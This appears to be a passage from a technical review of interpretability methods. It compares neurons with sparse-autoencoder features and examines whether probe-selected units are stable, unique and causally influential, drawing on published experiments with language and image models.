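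Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. In image models with newer designs, Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. If this working hypothesis is right, neurons are a much stronger baseline in current models than they were when researchers turned to SAEs.

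*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) responds to the idea that neurons are sparse. It repeats in 23 open models a sparsity measurement that Tigges and colleagues made in one: how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A few hundred neurons may be enough for one grammatical behaviour, but a full account of what a large model does on a single token would need far more.

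### SAE probes and ordinary probes

Detecting a concept does not require selecting units, because an ordinary probe can use the whole activation vector. An SAE therefore improves detection only if a probe on its features outperforms a probe on that vector.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods applied to raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between the two classes. The ordinary methods were logistic regression and four others, including a small neural network.

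When several methods are compared on over a hundred tasks, an SAE probe is bound to score best on some of them by chance. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on validation data and then uses it on new data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among the options. With SAE probes available, the practitioner would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would have been slightly lower than without them.

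The researchers expected SAE probes to be more useful when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a small set of meaningful features should be harder to overfit. They found no average improvement in any of these conditions. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, because it responded mainly to the English words.

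Another experiment shows how much such results depend on the baseline. Ordinary probes usually use only the last token of a text. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, and its win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the ordinary probe use all the tokens too, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of its apparent wins had come from using more of the text.

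These results are evidence against the claim that SAEs improve detection, but weaker evidence about whether the features are meaningful. An SAE computes its features from the same activations that the ordinary probe uses and loses some information, so even a perfect set of features might give a probe only a small advantage. The comparison also gives one probe a limited number of features and the other the complete activation vector. To test whether features are better units than neurons, an experimenter would have to give a probe equal numbers of each.

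### Steering with SAE features

SAEs also seemed to fail at steering. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, a language model rates steered texts from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction, and on including the target concept. SAE features did worse than several simple methods, including asking the model to mention the concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that many features had the wrong labels. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if the posts on which it fired often were mostly the posts with that tag. After filtering, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA but below prompting.

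As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen compared their selected features with random ones from the same SAE. Both groups kept their existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. The selected features steered better, so the improvement did not come only from the new labels.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker. AxBench set the concepts in advance, and methods had to steer towards all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen used the concepts that the SAE's features matched best, and they tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used a single strength for all SAE features. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. A fairer test would use the Stack Exchange tags to build a simple steering direction as well, such as the difference between the average activations of posts with and without the tag, and compare it with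 the SAE feature for the same concept. The results do show that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen SAE features can do.

### Finding concepts without labels

Most of these comparisons test SAEs on tasks that a method using labels can also do. But an L1 probe needs labels, so it can only find units for a concept that someone has already thought of. An SAE learns its features without labels, and people interpret them afterwards.

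Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature, which fired on ungrammatical sentences, disagreed with many of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. A majority vote of three language models later suggested that about a quarter of those labels were wrong.

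They then showed that an ordinary probe could have led them to both discoveries. On 2.8 million tokens of other text, the human-or-ChatGPT probe responded most strongly to punctuation. The grammar probe also flagged mislabelled sentences, although the SAE feature classified them more accurately. In both cases, though, they checked the ordinary probe only after the SAE results had pointed to the problem. An ordinary probe also gives a single direction that may mix several clues, whereas SAE features can separate them for people to check individually.

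SAEs are not the only way to find concepts without labels, since neurons also exist before anyone has labelled anything. Shone and Dunlap used no labelled examples to choose neurons, relying instead on each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most, and what it added to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered the model about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

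A researcher who claims that an SAE was necessary for a discovery should therefore have the same people, or the same language model, describe the SAE's features, plain neurons and a random dictionary, with the same amount of time for each. The useful measure is the number of concepts found in each set that hold up on new text. Shen's test on medical attributes comes closest, but it used expert labels to find the best unit for each attribute and did not include real neurons.

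## Whether the selected units are the only ones that would do

In the invented model with the French neurons, A and B did exactly the same job. Exact copies are probably rare in real networks, but near-copies can undermine a localisation claim in the same way.

### How L1 selection chooses between near-copies

Suppose that the activations of A and B have a correlation of 0.97. In one sample, A has a correlation of 0.40 with the label, and B has one of 0.39. The data are standardised, and the probe minimises squared error with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1. A comes in first because its correlation is higher, and it gets a weight of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. B gets a weight only if the correlation that A leaves unexplained is larger than the penalty:

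0.39 − 0.97 × 0.30 = 0.099

This is just under 0.1, so B's weight is exactly zero. B would have had a weight of 0.29 without A in the data.

In a second sample, B might have a correlation of 0.40 and A one of 0.39, so the probe would keep B and drop A. Such swaps are common. If the two neurons have the same correlation in the long run, the gap between their correlations in a sample of 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so a gap of 0.01 in either direction would not be unusual. The two probes would make almost the same predictions even though they share no neurons.

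Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, pointed out that L1 selection tends to keep only one member of a highly correlated group, with no preference for which one. If two inputs are identical, the best solution isn't unique, because moving weight from one to the other changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a similar result for near-copies, using two equally good measurements of a hidden cause and a weaker, independent signal. With enough data, each measurement has a chance of about one half of entering the model first, and the next input to enter is the weaker signal rather than the other measurement.

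### Remedies from statistics

An L2 penalty avoids the swap because it favours sharing. Giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0 costs 1² + 0² = 1, while giving each a weight of 0.5 costs only 0.5. The *elastic net*, which Zou and Hastie introduced, adds an L1 and an L2 penalty together. These are the weights in the first sample:

| Penalty | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 |
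| L2, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Elastic net (both penalties) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The two columns swap places in the second sample, which changes the L2 and elastic-net weights by only 0.01 but the L1 weights by 0.30. Unlike an L2 penalty alone, the elastic net can still set the weight of an uninformative neuron to zero. Zou and Hastie proved that the difference between the elastic-net weights of two neurons with correlation ρ has an upper bound proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)). This bound is about three times larger at a correlation of 0.7 than at 0.97, so the elastic net gives similar weights to near-copies much more reliably than to loosely related neurons.

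Another remedy is to repeat the selection and count. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed drawing a random half of the data many times, running the selection on each half, and keeping the variables that appear in at least a share π of the runs. If each run picks q of p variables on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

For ten neurons out of 348,160 and π = 0.6, the bound is 0.0014. The proof assumes that the selection is equally likely to pick any irrelevant variable, which is doubtful in a network where some irrelevant neurons are closely correlated with relevant ones. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes a variant that uses pairs of non-overlapping halves, for which the bound holds even with a single pair.

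Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled all but six of the genes, so that only those six could still predict vitamin production. An ordinary L1 model tuned for prediction included 14 of the shuffled genes. With repeated sampling, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly, and all six did when they also added randomness to the selection itself.

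Near-copies cause trouble here too, because each run tends to pick only one of them. A and B would each appear in about half of the runs, so a threshold of 0.6 would discard both, although nearly every run picked one or the other. In a simulation by Faletto and Bien, ten close measurements of the most important hidden cause ranked below many weaker signals for this reason. They recommend grouping correlated variables first and counting how often a run picks any member of the group.

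For the same reason, two selections can have a low Jaccard overlap without differing in substance. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer data. Two pairs of genes have no gene in common, but each gene in one pair has a correlation of at least 0.97 with a gene in the other, so models built on the two pairs make almost the same predictions. The paper proposes comparing the spaces of predictions that linear models on each selection could make. For single units, this measure is the squared correlation, so A and B have a similarity of 0.94 but a Jaccard overlap of 0.

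### Five diagnostics for hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues turned these concerns into a protocol and applied it to the hallucination neurons of the original H-Neurons study. They recommend five checks for any study that claims to have located a behaviour in a few neurons:

1. *Correlation.* Find each selected neuron's highest correlation with any unselected one. If more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a partner above 0.7, other neurons may serve as well.
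2. *Bootstrap stability.* Repeat the selection at least five times on data resampled with replacement. An average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 between runs is a warning sign.
3. *L1 against L2.* Train an L2 probe and take the same number of neurons with the largest weights. Fewer than half in common is a warning sign.
4. *Intervention.* Compare the effect of editing the selected neurons with that of editing random neurons from the same layers.
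5. *Overlap across datasets and models.* Repeat the selection elsewhere and count the shared neurons. An overlap near zero suggests that the neurons are specific to one dataset.

The experiment used two models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, and 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine). Each model answered every question ten times, and the analysis included only questions with ten right answers or none. Detection worked in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the AUROC was above 0.95 on BioASQ in both models and only 0.628 and 0.612 on NQ-Open.

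They report the first three checks for Gemma 3 4B:

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| With an unselected partner above 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average bootstrap Jaccard overlap | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Also among the top L2 neurons | 10% | 25% | 0% |

(The TriviaQA column comes from a repeat of the experiment, which selected ten neurons where the first run had selected nine.)

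Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a partner above the threshold. A Jaccard overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten neurons means that they share six or seven. The selection is therefore far from random, but rerunning it on resampled data would typically drop about a third of the named neurons.

In the fifth check, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. Drawing ten and eight neurons at random from 348,160 would give an average overlap of 0.0002, so four shared neurons is far more than chance predicts (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷). But almost any two selections that favour active neurons in informative layers would overlap more than random draws do. A more useful comparison would be with neurons that an L1 probe selects for an unrelated label.

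The detectors transferred to new questions better than the lists of neurons did. A probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the neurons selected for the two datasets did not overlap. This is more direct evidence of substitutes than any of the correlations, because it shows that different neurons can be used for the same detection task.

### What the intervention results support

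Cavus and colleagues ran the fourth check on two of the six combinations, with 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |

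On TriviaQA, the selected neurons lower accuracy by 2.4 points, but only 1.0 point of that, or five questions in every 500, is specific to the selection. On BioASQ, the selected neurons lower accuracy by 0.9 points, while the random ones raise it by twice as much, 1.8 points.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppression has a significant effect that random neurons do not reproduce. On BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while zeroing seven random neurons raised it by 1.8 points. The random neurons did not reproduce the direction of the effect, but the size of their effect suggests that a 0.9-point change is well within what an arbitrary edit might do. Subtracting the random result to claim a specific effect of 2.7 points would make sense only if zeroing random neurons reliably improved the model's medical answers, and nothing in the study suggests that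 it does.

The significance tests leave out the random condition, and the table gives no spread for it, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on which random neurons were chosen. The TriviaQA result only weakly supports a causal claim about these neurons, and the BioASQ result doesn't support one. The case against unique localisation does not depend on either result.

### Objections to the protocol

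The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge, and a correlation of 0.7 does not make two units interchangeable. If B predicts the label only through its link with A, its correlation with the label is 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28, which makes it a much poorer predictor than A. The highest correlations in the study ranged from 0.613 to 0.973, so some of the 19 partners may be good substitutes and others not.

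Part of the correlation may also come from how the study measures activity. It divides each neuron's contribution by the length of its block's whole output, so all the neurons in a layer share a denominator. On answers where that output is short, all their values rise together, even if the activations are unrelated. Repeating the first check on raw activations would show how much this matters.

The bootstrap check has a milder problem. Each resampled dataset contains about 63% of the original examples, and any two resampled datasets have about 40% of the originals in common. The selected neurons would therefore differ somewhat between runs even if no neuron had a near-copy.

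The comparison of L1 with L2 is the least informative of the five, because the two rankings are expected to differ when neurons are correlated. For example, the probes' inputs might include ten near-copies like A and B, plus a neuron that is unrelated to them and has a correlation of 0.12 with the label. With the penalties used above, the L1 probe gives the best of the ten a weight of 0.30 and the unrelated neuron 0.02. The L2 probe spreads its weight over all ten, so that none gets more than 0.05, and the unrelated neuron comes first with 0.06. Zero overlap at the top of the two lists would then reflect the size of the group. The first check had already detected that group, so the two results are not independent evidence.

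### Correlated neighbours as a control

The fourth check uses random neurons, which will almost never include a near-copy of a selected neuron, as in the French example. Cavus and colleagues suggest a stricter control that draws the comparison neurons from those that correlate strongly with a selected one, but leave it for future work.

To run this control, an experimenter would pair each selected neuron with a neighbour, the unselected neuron in the same layer that correlates with it most strongly on the training data, using no neighbour twice. The experimenter would then train a new probe on the neighbours and test it on fresh data to see whether they predict the behaviour as well as the selected neurons do. Next, the experimenter would apply the same edit to the neighbours to see whether they influence the behaviour as much. If the neighbours match the selected neurons on both tests, the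 claim that the behaviour is localised in the selected neurons fails, no matter how badly random neurons do.

The neighbours might also predict well but have little effect when edited, since two neurons can fire on the same text and add quite different vectors to the residual stream. The selected neurons would then have an effect that their neighbours lack, which is much stronger evidence for localisation than beating a random set. Editing both sets together is also useful, because when two neurons do the same job, the network's behaviour may hardly change until both are removed.

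Yavuz comes closest to testing substitutes by intervention. The experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate step "Simba" and the answer "Scar". Yavuz ran the model on a simpler question asking for the film's main character, then copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the model's run on the full question. This usually shifted the model's preference from "Scar" to "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

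Changing the preferred answer rarely required all 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Among the questions where the 12 neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. In those cases, a study that found only one of the subsets would have identified a real causal effect but wrongly localised it to that subset.

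Such alternatives were more common when the original answer had a small lead over the intermediate one (13 of 15 questions) than when it had a large lead (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs checking on new questions. Where the experiment found no alternative, one may still exist among the neurons that were not selected, because every subset came from the same 12 neurons.

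### Agreement between selection methods

If only one set of neurons would do, different methods should find it. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues tested this on BERT and two similar models in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023). They compared six ways of ranking units for concepts such as parts of speech, including L1, L2 and elastic-net probes and the difference of class means. Their units were the 768 coordinates of each layer's output rather than MLP neurons.

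The paper's abstract reports that the methods share over 60% of their top units, but only the best-matched pairs overlap that much. The difference of means and the elastic net overlapped by up to 66%, and L1 and the elastic net by up to 64%. L2 never overlapped with another method by more than 29%. In BERT, the method that agreed best with the others had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.27, compared with 0.02 for a random ranking.

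Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that a method has found the right units. Agreement is reasonable evidence that the units carry information, since six methods are unlikely to agree by chance. However, Fan and colleagues concede that methods with a shared bias will also agree. A method also scores lower if it picks a near-copy of a unit the others chose, even though that isn't a mistake.

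More recent work on circuits found even less agreement. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used integrated gradients and RelP to look for the neurons behind six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the top 10% of neurons, then kept those that appeared in at least half. The two methods' sets for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.16.

For most tasks, removing such a set lowered accuracy more than removing random neurons did, so two largely different sets can both pass a causal test with a random control. The neurons they share might account for the whole effect, which an experimenter could check by removing the shared and unshared neurons separately. In the median case, the sets also included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example, so even a single method does not find one fixed group of neurons responsible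 for a task.

### Whether SAEs learn the same features twice

The SAE features available for selection can differ from one training run to the next. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a feature as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same partner. The table gives the share of reproduced features in Gemma-2-2B.

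| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At the smaller budgets, scores for reconstruction and single-feature probing were already close to those of the full SAE. A good score on such tests is therefore no evidence that another SAE would contain the same features. The percentages might also be lower for SAEs that started from different random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number, which suggests that these SAEs started from the same weights.

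In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs from different starting points on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in a given SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a close match. Features recurred in about 75% of the other runs on average, but many recurred in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less.

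The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Each SAE apparently divided that region into different directions. This resembles the case of A and B, where the signal is stable but the unit chosen to represent it varies. A claim about the region could therefore hold even when a claim about one feature in it does not.

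Testing whether two matching features are real substitutes requires intervening on them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) did this in two image models by ablating a feature, separately ablating its closest match in an SAE trained from a different seed, and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

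The same test would suit studies of language models that report a single important feature. The experimenter would train a second SAE from another seed, find the matching feature, and repeat the ablation or steering with it. If the matching feature has the same effect, the result does not depend on one training run. If no single feature in the second SAE has that effect, the experimenter can try ablating several together, since the second SAE may have split the same direction into parts.

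## Whether units that predict a behaviour also influence it

A network can encode information that it doesn't use. Suppose a model is asked "What is 12 + 30?" in several languages. A probe can easily identify the language from the activations, but the model doesn't need it to find the answer, which is 42 in every language. A detection claim, which is about what units encode, therefore doesn't establish a causal claim, which is about what the model uses.

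*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the explicit distinction between predicting a behaviour and influencing it to amnesic probing, a 2021 method. Researchers removed the information that a probe had found from a model's activations, then measured how much worse the model did. The properties that probes read most accurately did not necessarily matter most for the task. Vankadaru and colleagues similarly found neurons that predicted medical hallucinations well but gave no reliable way to change them.

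### One probe for ranking and scoring

Researchers used to rank units with a probe and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe performed on the top k units. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) pointed out that this score mixes the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. The score also measures only what the units encode, not whether they influence behaviour.

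Their main experiments used multilingual BERT, which represents each word by 768 coordinates in every layer. They looked for the coordinates that carry grammatical properties, such as tense and gender, in nine languages and three layers, which gave 156 combinations. They compared three rankings:

- *Linear* trains a linear probe and ranks the coordinates by the size of their weights.
- *Gaussian* trains a probe that assumes every coordinate is normally distributed, then repeatedly adds the coordinate that improves its performance most.
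- *Probeless* trains nothing. It ranks coordinates by the difference between their averages for different labels, added up over all pairs of labels.

Antverg and Belinkov tested the linear probe and the Gaussian probe on every ranking, its reverse and a random order, to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking outperformed the random order, which outperformed every reversed ranking. In the others, one of the probes did better with random or reversed coordinates than the other did with the top coordinates from its own ranking. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better because it had memorised which words had which label, and sometimes did worse because the activations were not normally distributed. If each probe had been tested only on its own ranking, these differences between probes would have looked like differences between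 rankings.

With the probe held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets and the linear ranking was best for large ones. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

The order changed when they intervened. They shifted the top k coordinates from their average for one label towards their average for another, such as from present to past tense, with larger steps for higher-ranked coordinates. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the success rate in the last layer and the number of coordinates after which changing more stopped helping.

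| | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Across the nine combinations of these three properties and three layers, Probeless had the highest success rate in five and never needed more coordinates than another ranking. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that Probeless tends to choose units that the model uses. In a second model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless.

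However, the edit favours Probeless. It moves each coordinate by a multiple of the difference between two averages, and Probeless ranks coordinates by that same difference. With two labels, the k coordinates Probeless ranks highest therefore receive the largest total shift of any k coordinates. Its edits also caused more errors unrelated to the property, as one would expect from larger edits. The experiment clearly shows that the best ranking for a probe need not be the best for an intervention, but it is weaker evidence that Probeless finds the units that matter most.

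Antverg and Belinkov zeroed about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 without raising the model's error rate. For Spanish gender, zeroing the top 50 Probeless coordinates in that layer successfully changed the gender in none of the predictions, whereas shifting the same 50 succeeded in 37%. Someone who tried only ablation might have concluded that the model did not use these 50 coordinates.

### Selective units in image networks

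Researchers found the same problem in image networks with *selective* units, which respond much more strongly to one class of image than to others. These units are good detectors, but according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), early studies that ablated units one at a time found them no more important to the network than unselective units. Experiments that ablated many units together suggested that selectivity helps slightly. Redundancy between units can explain the difference.

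In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) ablated groups of units in four image networks. Removing highly selective units lowered performance only slightly, and only in some cases. The units that probes ranked highly overlapped only weakly with those whose removal did the most damage. Selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

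A unit's activity should affect its influence because zeroing the unit removes its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. A unit whose activation is 0.01 for cats and 0 for everything else separates the classes perfectly, but removing it changes almost nothing unless its outgoing weights are huge. Standardising the activations makes an L1 probe fairer as a detector, but it hides these differences in activation size. Hayne and colleagues suggest that probes are still somewhat useful because the units they select partly overlap with those that influence the behaviour.

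A small drop in overall accuracy can also hide a large effect on one behaviour. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately in AlexNet, a network trained here to recognise places. Removing a unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognising bedrooms and hotel rooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class. That figure exaggerates the typical damage because it uses the worst-hit class for each unit, but the bed unit clearly mattered for the scenes one would expect. A study that selects units for predicting a behaviour should therefore measure both that behaviour and general performance after the edit.

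### What observation cannot tell

How much a unit matters depends on what the experimenter does to it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define a quantity for this, called *intervention attribution*. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(H) the change that an edit makes to the activations. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output rises as each activation increases. The attribution is the average over prompts of the edit times the gradient:

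α(Δ) = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ]

The dot means multiplying the change in each activation by its gradient and adding the results. If ablation lowers a neuron's activation from 3 to 0, and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the attribution on that prompt is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This only estimates the real effect, because the gradient may change between 3 and 0.

Observation without intervention often cannot determine the effect of changing one unit alone. For example, the French neurons A and B always have the same activation and together add 4 points to the total on French text. The recorded activations and totals would be the same whether A added all 4 points and B none, B added all 4 and A none, or A added 10 and B took away 6. Ablating A, however, would lower the total by 4, 0 or 10 points respectively. More text would not help, because A and B never differ. Correlations, AUROCs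 and L1 weights are all computed from the same records, so they cannot determine the effect of changing A alone either.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, the observations are compatible with any attribution, positive or negative. The theorem assumes only that the network's function could be any of a broad class of smooth functions. Anyone who has the network's weights can avoid the problem by calculating the gradient.

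In their experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation, partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. Each group therefore had at most 11 prompts. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, while the activations have thousands of coordinates. With enough varied text, the activations might vary in every direction, and the theorem would no longer apply. But it would still be hard to estimate accurately the separate effects of neurons that are near-copies of each other.

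### Three ways a probe misjudges an edit

One can use a probe to predict an edit's effect by multiplying the probe's weight by the average change in the activation. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution consists of exactly three terms. They give a small example of each, shown here with the change the edit would actually cause.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual change |
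|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the gap comes from curvature. The probe fits a straight line across prompts, and the line from −1 to 1 has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. Guo and colleagues call the gap due to curvature the Stein residual.

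The middle row shows the same problem as A and B. A probe on x₁ attributes x₂'s effect to x₁ because the two always change together, but the edit changes only x₁. This is the *omitted-variable* term, which also arises when a probe reads only the last token of a prompt and the edit changes earlier tokens.

The bottom row shows the *edit-gradient covariance*. Ablation changes a unit most on the prompts where it is most active, and the model may be unusually sensitive to the unit on those prompts. In this example, the edit is −2 where the gradient is 1 and 0 where the gradient is 0, so the average product is −1. The probe's prediction is only −0.5, because it multiplies the average edit, −1, by a slope of 0.5.

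In this last example, however, the probe correctly predicts the effect of ablation, while the gradient-based attribution is twice the actual effect. The attribution is too large because the output flattens as x falls from 2 to 0, and the gradient at 2 doesn't capture that change. Researchers therefore need to check gradients against real interventions as well.

### Gradients and probes against real ablations

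Guo and colleagues ran these checks on SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts covered eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and addition. They selected candidate features with FDFI, a feature-importance method that uses only activations and outputs. For steering, a candidate's attribution was typically 3 to 5% of the probe's weight, so the probe overstated the effect of steering by a factor of roughly 20 to 35.

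They then ablated the features one at a time. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect 91 to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

The probe seems to do worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time. This is mostly because it read only the last token and predicted no change for any feature inactive there. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. A fairer comparison uses only the 331 cases in their breakdown by feature and task where the probe and the attribution both predicted a noticeable change. They agreed on its direction in 217 of these, or about two thirds. A probe's sign therefore gives some indication of an effect's direction, but a poor one.

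Guo and colleagues partly solved the problem by averaging each feature's score over all the prompt tokens. The probe then almost always predicted some change, but its predictions were typically 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution and had the opposite sign in 16 to 54% of cases.

Attribution is less accurate for strong edits. When Guo and colleagues pushed the candidates by as much as their highest observed activation, the attribution had the right sign for about 95 to 98% of them, compared with 65 to 83% for the probe. At five times that strength, for most features, the actual effect per unit of push differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size.

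### Choosing features by attribution

Guo and colleagues tested how well selection rules choose features that have an effect, which is different from predicting the effect. For each task, they used six rules to build sets of up to ten features, then ablated each set on prompts that the attribution rule had not used. The table shows how much more ablating the attribution sets changed the answer's log-probability, on average, than ablating the sets from the other five rules, in standard deviations.

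| Rival selection rule | Lead of attribution | 95% interval | Comparisons won by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of probe weight | 1.06 | 0.37 to 2.30 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation with the output | 0.95 | 0.29 to 2.15 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 0.28 to 2.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference of class means | 0.72 | 0.06 to 1.80 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | −0.18 to 1.44 | 23 of 28 |

Gemma-2-9B raised the averages considerably, because the leads there were several times larger than in the other models. The interval for the advantage over FDFI includes zero, so that advantage could be due to the choice of tasks.

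The way Guo and colleagues assembled the sets also favoured attribution. They chose the set whose attributions had the largest total, so its features all pushed the answer in the same direction. The other rules didn't account for the direction of each feature's effect, so their sets could mix features that raise the answer's probability with features that lower it, and the effects would partly cancel. A fairer comparison would sort each rule's candidates by sign and build each set from features of one sign.

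The experiments included neither an L1 probe nor random features. An L1 probe trained with squared error on standardised activations selects the same single feature as correlation, so the second row suggests that small L1 sets might also have done badly. Larger L1 sets could do better because an L1 probe avoids near-duplicates. Without random sets for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the correlation or rank-test sets achieved.

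### Enriched features under ablation

Researchers often name an SAE feature after the tokens that are unusually common when it fires. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines whether features named this way also affect the model's predictions of those tokens. The experimenters trained SAEs on four layers of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For the token most associated with each feature, they calculated an *enrichment* score, which is how many times more often that token comes next when the feature fires than it does overall. A feature passed if its score was above 4.

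A control experiment applied the same test to four meaningless units from each layer: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that almost never fired. All 16 failed, but a much less demanding threshold would also have rejected them. None scored above 1.2, whereas the real features used to make the shuffled and noisy versions scored between 137 and 187.

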